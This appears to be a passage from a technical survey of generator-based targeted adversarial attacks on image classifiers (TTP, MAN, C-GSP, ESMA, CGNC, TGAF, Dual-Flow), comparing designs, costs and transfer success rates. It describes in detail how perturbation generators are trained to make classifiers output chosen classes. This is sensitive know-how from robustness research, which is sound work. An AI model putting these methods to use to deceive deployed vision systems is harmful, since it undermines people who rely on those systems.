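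If generators rely on drawing a recognisable pattern, a smaller budget should hurt them more than it hurts per-image attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested this by halving the budget to 8. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP fell from 79.6% to 37.5% and Logit from 75.9% to 44.5%. With the four ResNets as surrogates, TTP dropped to 63.2% and Logit only to 92.6%. These results fit the explanation, but the pattern doesn't hold for every surrogate. Yang and colleagues also used a budget of 8, from Inception-v3 to VGG-16, and their generator reached 36.1% while Logit reached 2.1%.

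### What the attacks cost

Once trained, a generator is much faster than a per-image attack. Yang and colleagues timed Logit at about 3,900 milliseconds per attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and a generator at about 15 milliseconds. One step of a per-image attack takes about 13 milliseconds, so a generator makes a whole perturbation in roughly the same time.

The 8,000 attacks of the usual test take 31,200 seconds (about 8.7 hours) with Logit and 120 seconds with generators. With ResNet-152 as the source model, they take about 12.3 hours with Logit and 80 seconds with generators.

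These figures exclude training. An epoch is one pass through the training photos, so training $N$ separate generators for $E$ epochs each takes $N \times E$ epochs in total and produces $N$ networks to store. $E$ is 20 for TTP and 60 for TTAA, both with 50,000 training photos.

| Target classes | Epochs with TTP | Epochs with TTAA | Networks to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| 8 | 160 | 480 | 8 |
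| 1,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 |

Over 20 epochs, TTP perturbs a million photos and a million altered copies, and each of these two million images needs a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. A Logit attack needs 300 such passes. Training one TTP generator therefore takes about as much surrogate computation as 6,700 Logit attacks, not counting the generator's own computation. At 13 milliseconds per pass, on a single processor of the kind that Yang and colleagues timed, this comes to roughly 7 hours for one class, 58 hours for eight and 300 days for 1,000. Faster hardware would shorten these times but leave the ratio to Logit about the same.

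For a one-off test with 1,000 photos per class, separate generators therefore need more computation in total, despite their speed at run time. They become the better choice when each one serves more than about 6,700 photos, or when the attack has to produce a perturbation immediately. Training for only one epoch would lower that threshold to about 330 photos per class, at some loss of success rate. In the ablation on stylised images, Naseer and colleagues found that TTP after one epoch already beat GAP and CD-AP after 20.

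The training required also limits how many target classes have been tested. Naseer and colleagues went as far as 100, with a generator for each. With ResNet-50 as the source model, TTP's success rate averaged 74.3% over four victim models, compared with 79.7% for the original ten classes. Each generator still handled only one class, so the drop probably reflects harder targets. Yang and colleagues left single-target generators out of their comparison on the 2017 competition's task because its targets come from all 1,000 classes, and they would have had to train a generator for each. Logit can attack that task's 1,000 photos, each with its own target, in about 65 minutes. Single-target generators would need a new network for almost every photo, which is why work on large numbers of targets has turned to generators that share their weights between classes.

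## Training one generator for many classes from labels or text

The designer of a shared generator has to choose how to give the network the target class. In most designs, an encoder shrinks the photo into a feature map, a stack of small grids called channels, each of which records where in the photo some visual pattern occurs. The network mixes the target class into this map, and a decoder enlarges the result to the size of the photo. Early designs encoded the class as its position on a list, and later ones as a short text that contains its name.

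### MAN: all 1,000 classes in one network

Han, Dong and colleagues introduced the first shared generator, MAN (multi-target adversarial network), in *Once a MAN* (2019) and trained it to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. MAN receives the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers in which the entry for that class is 1 and the rest are 0. Its two versions mix this vector into the photo's features in different ways.

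MANc copies the vector to every position of the feature map. With $K$ classes this gives $K$ extra channels: the "sea lion" channel is 1 everywhere, and the others are 0 everywhere. The network stacks them onto the $C$ image channels, and a convolution, a layer that computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods, reduces the $C+K$ channels to $C$ again. MANr instead feeds the one-hot vector $t$ through two small layers,

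$$t' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range 0 to 1. It then multiplies each image channel by the matching entry of $t'$.

These operations are less alike than they look. Because a convolution is a weighted sum, its output in MANc splits into a part from the photo and a part from the label:

$$m'_k = (A * M)_k + b_k(c).$$

Here $M$ is the photo's feature map, $A$ holds the convolution's weights for the image channels, and $b_k(c)$ is a number that depends only on the class (apart from small effects at the image border). MANc therefore shifts each channel up or down by the same class-specific amount at every position, whereas MANr can only weaken channels. On ImageNet, MANc's attacks transferred better than MANr's to every network tested.

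MAN outputs the whole perturbed image $F(x,c)$, and its training loss has two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(F(x,c)),\,c\big) + \alpha\,\|x-F(x,c)\|_2.$$

The second term discourages large changes but sets no limit on them. The limit comes only at test time, when Han and colleagues rescale every perturbation to a fixed length:

$$\hat\delta = 10\sqrt{N}\;\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

where $N$ is the number of pixel values in the image. The root-mean-square change is then exactly 10 on the 0–255 scale. That is well within what the usual budget of 16 allows on this measure, but MAN may change a few pixel values by 50 if it changes the others less. Its success rates are therefore only roughly comparable with later ones.

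To test all 1,000 classes, Han and colleagues took 5,000 photos and gave each of them ten random targets.

| Surrogate and version | VGG-16 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) | ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MANc | 99.2 (surrogate) | 66.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16, MANr | 99.1 (surrogate) | 54.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152, MANc | 7.6 | 7.7 | 98.1 (surrogate) | 55.4 |
| ResNet-152, MANr | 5.8 | 6.1 | 98.2 (surrogate) | 49.7 |

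MAN transfers well to a close relative of its surrogate and hardly at all to the other family.

Sharing one generator among many target classes can't be the main reason MAN transfers poorly between model families, because generators trained for a single class also transferred badly. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, MANc reached 0.9% and GAP, the older single-target method, 0.5%. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, the rates were 3.6% for MANc, 20.5% for MANr and 19.2% for GAP, so sharing may well have hurt MANr in that direction. Fang and colleagues later wrote that the number of target classes "severely degrades" MAN's transfer, and Yang and colleagues cite Han and colleagues for the view that too many categories make transfer hard. Han and colleagues made that remark about the single-target generators, and they were referring to the number of classes in ImageNet.

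Another, simpler possible explanation is the amount of training. MAN trained for 280,000 steps of 32 photos, which is about 9 million perturbations in all, or some 9,000 per target class. A single-target generator in the same experiments trained for 120,000 steps, or 3.8 million photos, all for one class. That is more than 400 times as many per class, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having too many classes from the effect of training too little on each. However, 1,000 separate generators would need 120 million training steps and 7.8 billion weights, compared with 10.7 million weights for MANc.

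The same work includes a cleaner test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Han and colleagues trained MANr on ResNet-32 twice for the same number of steps, once with a fixed target and once with all ten, and compared the two on the same target. The shared generator did slightly worse on the surrogate itself (99.2% against 99.7%) but better on every other network, with 67.7% against 58.7% on VGG-16, 82.2% against 75.7% on VGG-19, and 93.4% against 90.5% on ResNet-14. Only about a tenth of its training was on that target. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between the targets pushes the network towards more general features. CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes and much smaller images than ImageNet, but this is still the most direct evidence that sharing by itself can help transfer.

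### C-GSP: a learned vector for each class

C-GSP, Yang and colleagues' shared generator, differs from MANc in two main ways. It replaces the raw one-hot vector with a learned vector and builds the perturbation budget into the network. One training step, for a panda photo and the target "sea lion", runs as follows.

1. Write "sea lion" as a one-hot vector $\mathbb{1}_c$.
2. Feed it to the mapping network, a small fully connected network with a normalisation layer. The output is a vector $w$ of $M$ numbers, which serves as the generator's own code for "sea lion".
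3. Run the panda photo through the encoder, which produces a feature map of $N$ channels, each a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions.
4. Copy $w$ to every position, which gives $M$ more channels of the same size, and stack the two. The map now has $N+M$ channels.
5. Run this map through residual and upsampling layers, which output one raw number $f$ for each pixel value in the photo.
6. Compute the perturbation $\delta = \epsilon\cdot\tanh(f)$ and add it to the panda.
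7. Update the generator from the surrogate's loss, as in any shared generator. This also adjusts the code for "sea lion".

Over many steps, the same weights learn to draw every class on the list, and only $w$ differs from one class to the next.

As in MANc, stacking $w$ onto the image channels makes the next convolution shift each channel by a class-specific amount. The mapping network mainly affects how easily training finds good shifts. With 1,000 classes, it also greatly reduces the number of weights, since the convolution no longer needs a separate input channel for every class.

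For the generator, Yang and colleagues also tried BigGAN, a network that creates an image from a class label and random noise. Its attacks worked poorly even on the surrogate. They say this is because random noise is much less varied than the large set of photos an encoder can learn from.

### Why tanh instead of clipping

CD-AP keeps its perturbations within the budget by clipping raw outputs above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and those below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. This is simple, but it interferes with training because the derivative of the clipped value with respect to the raw output $f$ is 1 inside the budget and 0 outside it. Once a raw output is outside the budget, a small change to it doesn't affect the loss, so backpropagation through it provides no gradient to move it back inside.

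With tanh the derivative is

$$\frac{d\delta}{df} = \epsilon\,\big(1-\tanh^2 f\big),$$

which is positive everywhere. It does shrink towards the limit. A pixel value that has used 90% of the budget passes on 19% of the maximum gradient, and one that has used 99% passes on 2%. So tanh weakens the signal at the edge of the budget without ever cutting it off. Unlike MAN's length penalty, it also guarantees that every perturbation respects the budget during training, so nobody has to rescale it afterwards.

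C-GSP also blurs the perturbation slightly, to help against classifiers hardened by training on adversarial images. The blurred perturbation stays within the budget because each of its values is a weighted average of numbers between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. C-GSP applies the blur during training, so the generator can learn patterns that survive it. A variant of CD-AP blurs only after training, which partly destroys the patterns its generator has learned. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, that variant averages 22.6% on six ordinary victims, while plain CD-AP averages 45.1%.

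### One network for eight classes, or eight networks

Yang and colleagues compared one C-GSP generator with eight CD-AP generators, one for each class in the usual test.

| Victim | C-GSP from Inception-v3 (%) | CD-AP from Inception-v3 (%) | C-GSP from ResNet-152 (%) | CD-AP from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 93.4 (surrogate) | 94.2 (surrogate) | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
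| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 60.1 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 93.2 (surrogate) | 96.6 (surrogate) |
| DenseNet-201 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 64.2 | 53.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 32.3 | 41.7 | 36.6 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| **Mean without the surrogate** | 51.1 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |

With eight target classes, C-GSP's single shared network succeeds more often than CD-AP's eight separate networks on all twelve pairs of surrogate and unseen victim, and slightly less often on the surrogates themselves.

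This gain can't be attributed to sharing alone, because the two methods also differ in projection (tanh against clipping) and in smoothing. Yang and colleagues name these two differences as the primary reason for CD-AP's deficit. Smoothing matters a lot against hardened classifiers. On three of them, C-GSP from Inception-v3 averages 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for CD-AP and 5.1% for its blurred variant, and sharing alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that large. Isolating the effect of sharing would require training C-GSP's own network eight times, each time with one fixed class and everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The same caution applies to C-GSP's lead over TTP in their experiments, since TTP trains on a different loss.

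Other results are less favourable to C-GSP. In *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Gao, Qi and colleagues compared one C-GSP generator with ten TTP generators on ten target classes, and TTP did better with every surrogate. Their own shared generator, ESMA (Easy Sample Matching Attack), outperformed both. The averages below cover seven victim models, including one vision transformer.

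| Surrogate | C-GSP, one generator (%) | TTP, ten generators (%) | ESMA, one generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.9 | 43.1 | 51.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| VGG-19 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.2 | 45.1 | 50.9 |

The size of the training set may explain part of the reversal. Gao and colleagues trained on 13,000 photos, about 1% of the ImageNet training set that Yang and colleagues used, and C-GSP seems to need a lot of data. When Fang and colleagues cut the training set to a quarter, C-GSP's average from ResNet-152 fell from 40.5% to 25.7%. TTP also learns from real photos of each target class, which may partly make up for a small training set. Still, the table contradicts the general claim that sharing a generator doesn't reduce performance, because C-GSP scored 2 to 6 points below separate generators, although ESMA scored 3 to 9 points above them.

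ESMA's main change to the conditioning is to fix the class codes before training the generator. Gao and colleagues found that codes learned from scratch tend to bunch together, so that the code for one class contains redundant information about others and training converges slowly. They therefore average the surrogate's outputs over the photos of each class, measure how far apart these averages lie, adjust the codes until the distances and angles between them follow the same pattern, and then freeze them. In a longer version of the work, *Investigating Deep Watermark Security*, Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024) say the aim is to attack the specified class "without confusion". Inside the generator, a small network turns the code into one number per channel and adds it after a convolution. This is an explicit form of MANc's class-specific shift.

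Gao and colleagues confirmed in an ablation that ESMA transfers much worse without the pretrained codes, at every length of training they tried. But the codes don't account for its whole lead. ESMA also has a different generator and a different loss, which pulls the surrogate's output for the perturbed panda towards its output for an "easy" sea lion photo, one that the surrogate classifies with a low loss and a small gradient. This loss requires labelled photos of every target class, which C-GSP doesn't need. However, ESMA is compact, with 4.4 million weights in total, while TTP has 7.8 million for each class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the one ESMA generator took about 23 hours to train, and the ten TTP generators took 26 hours on the same hardware.

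### CGNC: describing the target in words

A one-hot vector only marks "sea lion" as a separate class. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so "sea lion" is no closer to "dugong" than to "viaduct". Fang and colleagues argue that a generator conditioned this way has to learn everything about its targets from the surrogate, and therefore fits the surrogate's boundaries. Their design, CGNC (CLIP-guided generative network with cross-attention), takes the condition from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. CGNC handles the panda photo and the target "sea lion" in these steps.

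1. Put the class name into the prompt "a photo of a {class}" and feed the sentence to CLIP's text network. The output is an embedding $e$, a vector of 512 numbers. It depends only on the class, so the attacker can compute it once and store it.
2. Compress the embedding to 16 numbers with the purifier, a few fully connected layers whose weights the method normalises to keep them from magnifying small differences.
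3. Encode the panda photo. Copy the 16 numbers to every position of the feature map and stack them onto the image channels, as in C-GSP. Then shrink the map further, stack the same 16 numbers onto it again, and repeat. C-GSP does this only once.
4. Decode the result into a raw perturbation. Two cross-attention layers in the decoder bring in the original embedding with all its 512 numbers.
5. Apply $\epsilon\cdot\tanh$ as in C-GSP.

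Training takes ten epochs on ImageNet with the usual cross-entropy loss. The learning rate is 0.0002, ten times C-GSP's initial rate, and each step also uses an altered copy of each photo.

Cross-attention is a standard way to combine two kinds of data, such as text and image features. In CGNC it has the form

$$Q = zW_q,\quad K = eW_k,\quad V = eW_v,\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

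where $z$ holds the decoder's features, the three matrices $W$ are learned, and $d$ is the number of columns in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well the image features match each piece of text. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the rows of $V$.

In a text-to-image network, these weights can select different words for different parts of the image. CGNC uses CLIP's embedding, which is one vector for the whole sentence. If each photo attends only to its own embedding, there is a single weight, which softmax sets to 1 whatever the photo shows. The layer then outputs $eW_v$, a fixed vector for each class. Like concatenation, this provides a class-specific signal, but the signal enters later in the network and bypasses the purifier.

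The dimensions that Fang and colleagues print imply a different computation, in which $z$ and $e$ each have one row per photo in the batch. Taken literally, the weights would run across the batch, and a panda photo aimed at "sea lion" would also receive some of the text for its neighbours' targets. If the whole batch has the same target, the rows of $V$ are identical and the output is again $eW_v$. Anyone who reuses CGNC should check which computation the code performs, because in the second a photo's perturbation can depend on the other photos in its batch.

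On the usual eight target classes, CGNC's average success rate over six victim models is 52.8% with Inception-v3 as the source model and 58.4% with ResNet-152. The rate differs widely between targets. With ResNet-152, it is 72.1% for "sea lion" but 46.0% for "barometer".

With ResNet-152 as the source model, CGNC clearly improves on C-GSP's 47.0% success rate. It also does better against six transformer-based models, averaging 49.8% to C-GSP's 30.8%, although it reaches only 19.5% on the standard ViT-B. At half the usual perturbation budget, CGNC reaches 21.5% on VGG-16, compared with 15.5% for C-GSP.

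With Inception-v3 as the source model, CGNC's improvement over C-GSP is doubtful. C-GSP's original results average 51.1% over six victim models, but one of these is DenseNet-201, whereas Fang and colleagues tested DenseNet-121. On the five shared victims, CGNC averages 50.8% and C-GSP's original results average 52.0%. However, Fang and colleagues report much lower C-GSP figures for two of the five, which would put CGNC well ahead.

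CGNC also makes better use of limited data, at least in the results Fang and colleagues report. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it averages 45.8% when trained on half of ImageNet, compared with 40.5% for C-GSP trained on all of it. CGNC's average keeps rising with more data, to 51.2% with three quarters of the set and 58.4% with all of it. If they kept the number of epochs fixed, larger training sets also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the increase.

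### Does the text help?

Fang and colleagues attribute CGNC's success to the knowledge in CLIP's text embeddings, but their ablations complicate that explanation. The table shows success rates with ResNet-152 as the source model, on VGG-16 alone and averaged over VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201. The C-GSP row contains the original figures for the same four victim models.

| Generator | VGG-16 (%) | Mean of four victims (%) |
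|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| CGNC with one-hot labels, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| CGNC with text, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 59.2 |
| CGNC with one-hot labels and cross-attention | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| CGNC with text and cross-attention (full model) | 63.4 | 65.4 |
| Full model without the purifier | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Full model without repeated concatenation | 56.9 | 61.5 |

In the second row, CGNC has neither text nor cross-attention, so it is a label-conditioned generator like C-GSP, yet it scores 10 points more. That is over half of the full model's 18-point lead. Something else in the design or the training must account for those 10 points. The candidates are the purifier, the repeated concatenation, the altered copies of the photos and the higher learning rate. Fang and colleagues tested the first two only within the full model and did not test the last two.

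Without cross-attention, replacing one-hot labels with text adds only 0.1 points on VGG-16 and 1.7 on average. Each version has only one reported figure, so a difference this small could be chance variation between training runs. Adding cross-attention but keeping one-hot labels lowers the average by 2.7 points. With cross-attention in place, replacing the labels with text raises the average by 10.7 points. Text therefore helps CGNC substantially only when cross-attention feeds it to the decoder.

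The purifier matters even more. Without it, the full model drops to 53.2%, which is worse than the version with no text and no cross-attention. This may be because the encoder then has to stack 512 constant channels onto the photo's features at every stage, instead of 16. A generator that uses CLIP embeddings directly may well do worse than one that uses plain labels.

It is also unclear whether the meaning of the text plays any part. With a fixed list of eight classes, an embedding can't give the generator any information that a label doesn't, because each of them only identifies one of eight classes. Suppose the first layer that receives the embedding multiplies it by a matrix $W_1$. If the columns of a matrix $E$ are the eight embeddings, then

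$$W_1 e_c = (W_1E)\,\mathbb{1}_c.$$

A network with one-hot input and first-layer weights $W_1E$ would therefore compute the same function. So a suitable label-conditioned network could represent any function that CGNC can learn from text. Text can only help by making good weights easier to find, and ESMA's pretrained codes appear to help in the same way.

An easy way to test this is to replace the eight CLIP embeddings with eight fixed random vectors of 512 numbers, or to shuffle the prompts so that "sea lion" always gets the text for "viaduct". If transfer stayed at 65%, the benefit would come from having a long, dense vector, and CLIP's knowledge would be irrelevant. If it fell towards 55%, Fang and colleagues would be right that the meaning of the text helps. They report neither test. The one-hot versions don't settle the question, because a one-hot vector differs from an embedding in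 density and scale as well as in meaning. The argument applies only to a fixed list of classes, because a label gives the network no information about a class outside the training list, while a text embedding at least lies near those of related classes.

The prompt could probably be better. Fang and colleagues note that "a photo of a {class}" ties the embedding to the statistics of photographs, which may limit transfer when the images are paintings or cartoons. They suggest averaging the embeddings of many prompts, such as the eighty that CLIP's developers recommend, or learning the prompt. Text contributed so little without cross-attention that these changes would be worth trying on the full model first.

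Later work suggests that the rest of the generator matters too. Liu and colleagues put CGNC's text embeddings into a newer generator that fuses image and condition differently and uses random masking during training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average rose to 62.7%, almost 10 points above CGNC with the same text. With ResNet-152, it rose only from 58.4% to 59.9%. Changes outside the text encoding can evidently help as much as switching from labels to text, although this depends on the surrogate.

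Conditioning on labels or text limits how many target classes one generator can handle. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes this limit for label conditioning.

The second is spatial. A one-hot vector, a learned code and a sentence embedding are all lists of numbers, and when the encoder copies such a list to every position, the condition contains nothing about where a sea lion's flippers belong relative to its head. The generator has to learn that layout from the surrogate alone. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss of detail makes generators overfit to the surrogate, and they condition theirs on a two-dimensional map of the target instead. *Dual-Flow* (2025) keeps the text prompt but gives it to a diffusion model, a network already trained to generate images.

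## Using pretrained diffusion models in a shared generator

Two recent shared generators get the missing layout from a diffusion model, which has learned from captioned pictures how to draw a sea lion.

A diffusion model is a network that creates pictures by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to training pictures in many small steps and train the network to undo them. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step, while a text prompt steers what appears. Stable Diffusion, the public model behind both attacks, works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A LoRA adapter is a cheap way to retrain such a network. The attacker freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction to it,

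$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If $W$ is 1,280 by 1,280, it contains about 1.6 million weights, but a correction with $r=16$ has only 40,960.

### TGAF: a stored map of the target class

Liu and colleagues' generator, TGAF (2D Tensor-Guided Adversarial Fusion), uses the diffusion model only to describe the target. For a panda photo and the target "sea lion", it works as follows.

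1. Before training, put the class name and a short description of the class into a prompt and run Stable Diffusion 2 on it. The result is a latent of four channels, each a grid of 64 by 64 numbers. Save this map to disk.
2. Encode the panda photo into a feature map with a quarter of the photo's height and width. Bring the stored map to the same height and width with a convolution and average pooling.
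3. Stack the two and mix their channels with a 1×1 convolution, which treats every position separately. The top left corner of the panda's features therefore meets only the top left corner of the sea lion map.
4. Apply attention. Self-attention lets each position of the image features draw on all the others, and cross-attention lets it draw on every position of the sea lion map.
5. Decode the result and apply $\epsilon\cdot\tanh$, as in C-GSP.

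Training takes ten epochs on ImageNet with the usual cross-entropy loss, and blanks out random blocks of each perturbation.

Cross-attention can select among many positions in the stored map, whereas CGNC provides only a single text vector. For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the target map has 56 by 56 positions, so each part of the panda can take information from a different part of the sea lion.

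Liu and colleagues argue that whether a perturbation transfers depends on how completely it shows the target class (feature quality) and how much of the image it covers with that class's features (feature quantity). The argument for quality is that networks rely on different details, so the victim model may rely on one that the perturbation lacks. The argument for quantity is the same as the argument for planting many copies of the target in *Everywhere Attack*.

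Their illustration uses a photo of a trench coat, which ResNet-152 classifies correctly with a confidence of 1.0. With the buttons covered, the network outputs "lab coat" at 0.80 and "trench coat" at 0.15. Adding sea lion patches raises the confidence for "sea lion" to 0.87, and adding more raises it to 0.99. But this is one network's response to one photo, so it doesn't test transfer.

They also measured both properties on 1,000 images. Quality was the cosine similarity between a perturbation's feature vector and the average feature vector of real photos of the target class. For quantity, they used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contribute most to a class score, and computed the percentage of the image above a threshold. TGAF scored higher than C-GSP and CGNC on both, though the similarities ranged only from 0.61 to 0.67. The perturbations differ more visibly. The barometers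 from C-GSP and CGNC have no pointer or scale markings, and their figs are crowded at the edges of the image. But the three generators differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that quality or quantity causes the better transfer.

A more informative comparison is with the version of TGAF that Liu and colleagues conditioned on CLIP's text vectors. The stored maps raise TGAF's average over the six convolutional victims from 62.7% to 68.9% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 59.9% to 64.3% with ResNet-152.

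It is less clear why the stored maps help. TGAF's prompt includes a description of the class, while CGNC's contains only the name, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as in shape. If the same text vector fills every position, cross-attention also has no differences between positions to use, which may account for part of the drop in performance. With a fixed list of classes, a stored map only identifies the class, as a label does. A useful control would be a generator that learns its own map for each class from scratch, which takes only 131,072 numbers for eight classes. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from using values that can vary by position, and what Stable Diffusion has learned about the classes would be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

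The way TGAF combines the map with the photo matters more than the map itself. The next table gives averages with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The transformer-based victim models are ViT-B, Visformer and Swin-T.

| Version of TGAF | Six convolutional victims (%) | Three transformer-based victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64.3 | 48.6 |
| Without the convolution-based fusion | 61.6 | 50.0 |
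| Without the attention-based fusion | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| With CLIP vectors instead of maps | 59.9 | – |

Without attention, TGAF loses 12 points on convolutional victims and falls below CGNC's 58.4%, even though it still has the stored maps. That version is also a smaller network, which may explain some of the loss. Removing the convolution-based fusion slightly hurts transfer to convolutional networks and seems to help slightly against transformers. Liu and colleagues suspect that this fusion overfits to convolutional networks, but a difference of 1.4 points could also be chance.

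### Dual-Flow: the diffusion model as the generator

Dual-Flow uses the diffusion model itself to edit the panda photo, with no separate generator network. The model moves the photo a little way towards noise and then back along a different path. Time runs from 0, the clean photo, to 1, pure noise. At each time $t$ the model outputs a velocity $v(x,t)$, the direction and speed at which the picture $x$ should change. An attack on the panda photo with the target "sea lion" has three stages.

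1. **Forward flow.** Move the photo from time 0 to time 0.25 in six equal steps, with the original Stable Diffusion weights and an empty prompt.
2. **Reverse flow.** Move it back to time 0 in six steps, now with the LoRA adapter switched on and the prompt "a photo of a sea lion".
3. **Clipping.** Cut every pixel value that has moved by more than 16 back to the edge of the budget.

With $h = 0.25/6 \approx 0.042$ as the step size, the two flows are

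$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_\phi(x_t,t,\varnothing), \qquad x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the weights with the adapter, and $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt. If the reverse flow also used the original weights and an empty prompt, it would roughly retrace the forward flow and return the panda. The adapter and the prompt therefore turn the return path towards "sea lion". Neither flow needs the surrogate or its gradients at run time, unlike earlier diffusion-based attacks, which run a new optimisation for every photo.

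Only the adapter learns. During training, the attacker runs the forward flow and then updates the adapter at every reverse step, a procedure that *Dual-Flow* calls cascading distribution shift training. At time $t$ the picture is still partly noisy, so the surrogate can't classify it properly. The attacker therefore estimates the finished picture with a single long step,

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c),$$

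clips it to the budget, computes the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for "sea lion" and updates the adapter. The next reverse step starts closer to time 0 and gives a more accurate estimate. One pass along the reverse flow thus yields six updates, each on a picture that the adapter has already begun to change. At run time the adapter meets the same kind of half-changed pictures.

*Dual-Flow* includes a proof that an update at one step doesn't raise the loss at the next. If the steps are small and the functions smooth, the estimated images at times $t$ and $t-h$ are nearly identical, and so are the gradients of their losses. A small update that lowers one loss therefore lowers the other or leaves it unchanged. A second proof shows that there is a flow that raises the surrogate's confidence while always staying within the perturbation budget. Both proofs concern only the surrogate, so they don't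 explain why the attacks transfer to other models.

As in CD-AP, clipping during training cuts off the gradient outside the budget. *Dual-Flow* does this deliberately, so that the adapter learns only from changes that survive clipping. When it instead used a penalty for straying from the original diffusion path, the average for attacks from ResNet-152 fell from 70.8% to 56.1%. It did not compare clipping with tanh.

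### Why the flow is deterministic

Diffusion models can generate images deterministically (DDIM) or add fresh random noise at each step (DDPM). *Dual-Flow* compares its deterministic training with two versions that use random noise. The cascading version replaces the forward flow with noise added once, at time 0.25, and then trains along the reverse path. The other version adds noise at a randomly chosen time and trains only at that time. All versions use ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

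| Training | Sampler at run time | Surrogate (%) | Six victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, cascading | Deterministic | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| Noise at time 0.25, cascading | DDPM | 74.6 | 46.0 |
| Noise at time 0.25, cascading | DDIM | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| Noise at a random time | DDIM | 55.4 | 33.0 |
| Noise at a random time | DDPM | 29.2 | 14.9 |

The deterministic version leads the best stochastic one by almost 25 points. *Dual-Flow* attributes the gap to random noise weakening the link between successive updates and to errors accumulating over large steps. A simpler reason may also be that random noise destroys some details of the panda photo, which the deterministic forward flow preserves in a form the reverse flow can recover. The reverse flow then has to fill in the missing details, and its errors use up the perturbation budget without making the picture more like a sea lion. The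 stochastic versions' lower success on the surrogate itself fits either explanation.

Training at random times causes a different problem. The adapter is trained only on photos with noise added, but at run time its own earlier steps have already altered the picture. More reverse steps take the picture further from the training data. As the number of steps grows, the success rate of this version drops quickly, while that of the two cascading versions rises.

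### What Dual-Flow draws

Before clipping, Dual-Flow's output keeps the layout and colours of the original photo but looks much more like the target class. Classifiers other than the surrogate assign about 94% of these images to the target class, whether the surrogate is Inception-v3 or ResNet-152. Clipping to the usual perturbation budget lowers this rate by at least 20 points, to 74.0% with Inception-v3 and 70.8% with ResNet-152.

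The perturbations also work without the photo, which *Dual-Flow* tests by repeating Yang and colleagues' experiment. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the six other networks output the target class for an average of 72.0% of Dual-Flow's perturbations and 13.8% of CGNC's. With ResNet-152 as the source, the averages are 73.1% and 30.4%. CGNC's perturbations consist mostly of small repeated patterns, while Dual-Flow's resemble whole objects.

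This is good evidence that Dual-Flow draws the target class more recognisably, but it doesn't measure how much of the transfer comes from that. CGNC's perturbations from Inception-v3 reach 52.8% when added to photos, about four times their rate on their own, so a pattern can work well on a photo without being recognisable by itself.

### Success rates

Neither the TGAF paper nor the Dual-Flow paper compares the two methods directly, but both use the usual test and budget. The table shows their published results side by side.

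| Victim | TGAF from Inception-v3 (%) | Dual-Flow from Inception-v3 (%) | TGAF from ResNet-152 (%) | Dual-Flow from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 98.2 (surrogate) | 90.1 (surrogate) | 62.6 | 69.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 97.8 (surrogate) | 92.4 (surrogate) |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
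| GoogLeNet | 66.9 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| VGG-16 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| **Mean without the surrogate** | 68.9 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 70.8 |

Dual-Flow is ahead on ten of the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, and leads by 5 to 6 points on average. Differences in the test set-up are unlikely to explain this, because both papers also ran CGNC and their CGNC results agree to within 0.1 points on every victim. Both new methods clearly beat CGNC's averages of 52.8% and 58.4%.

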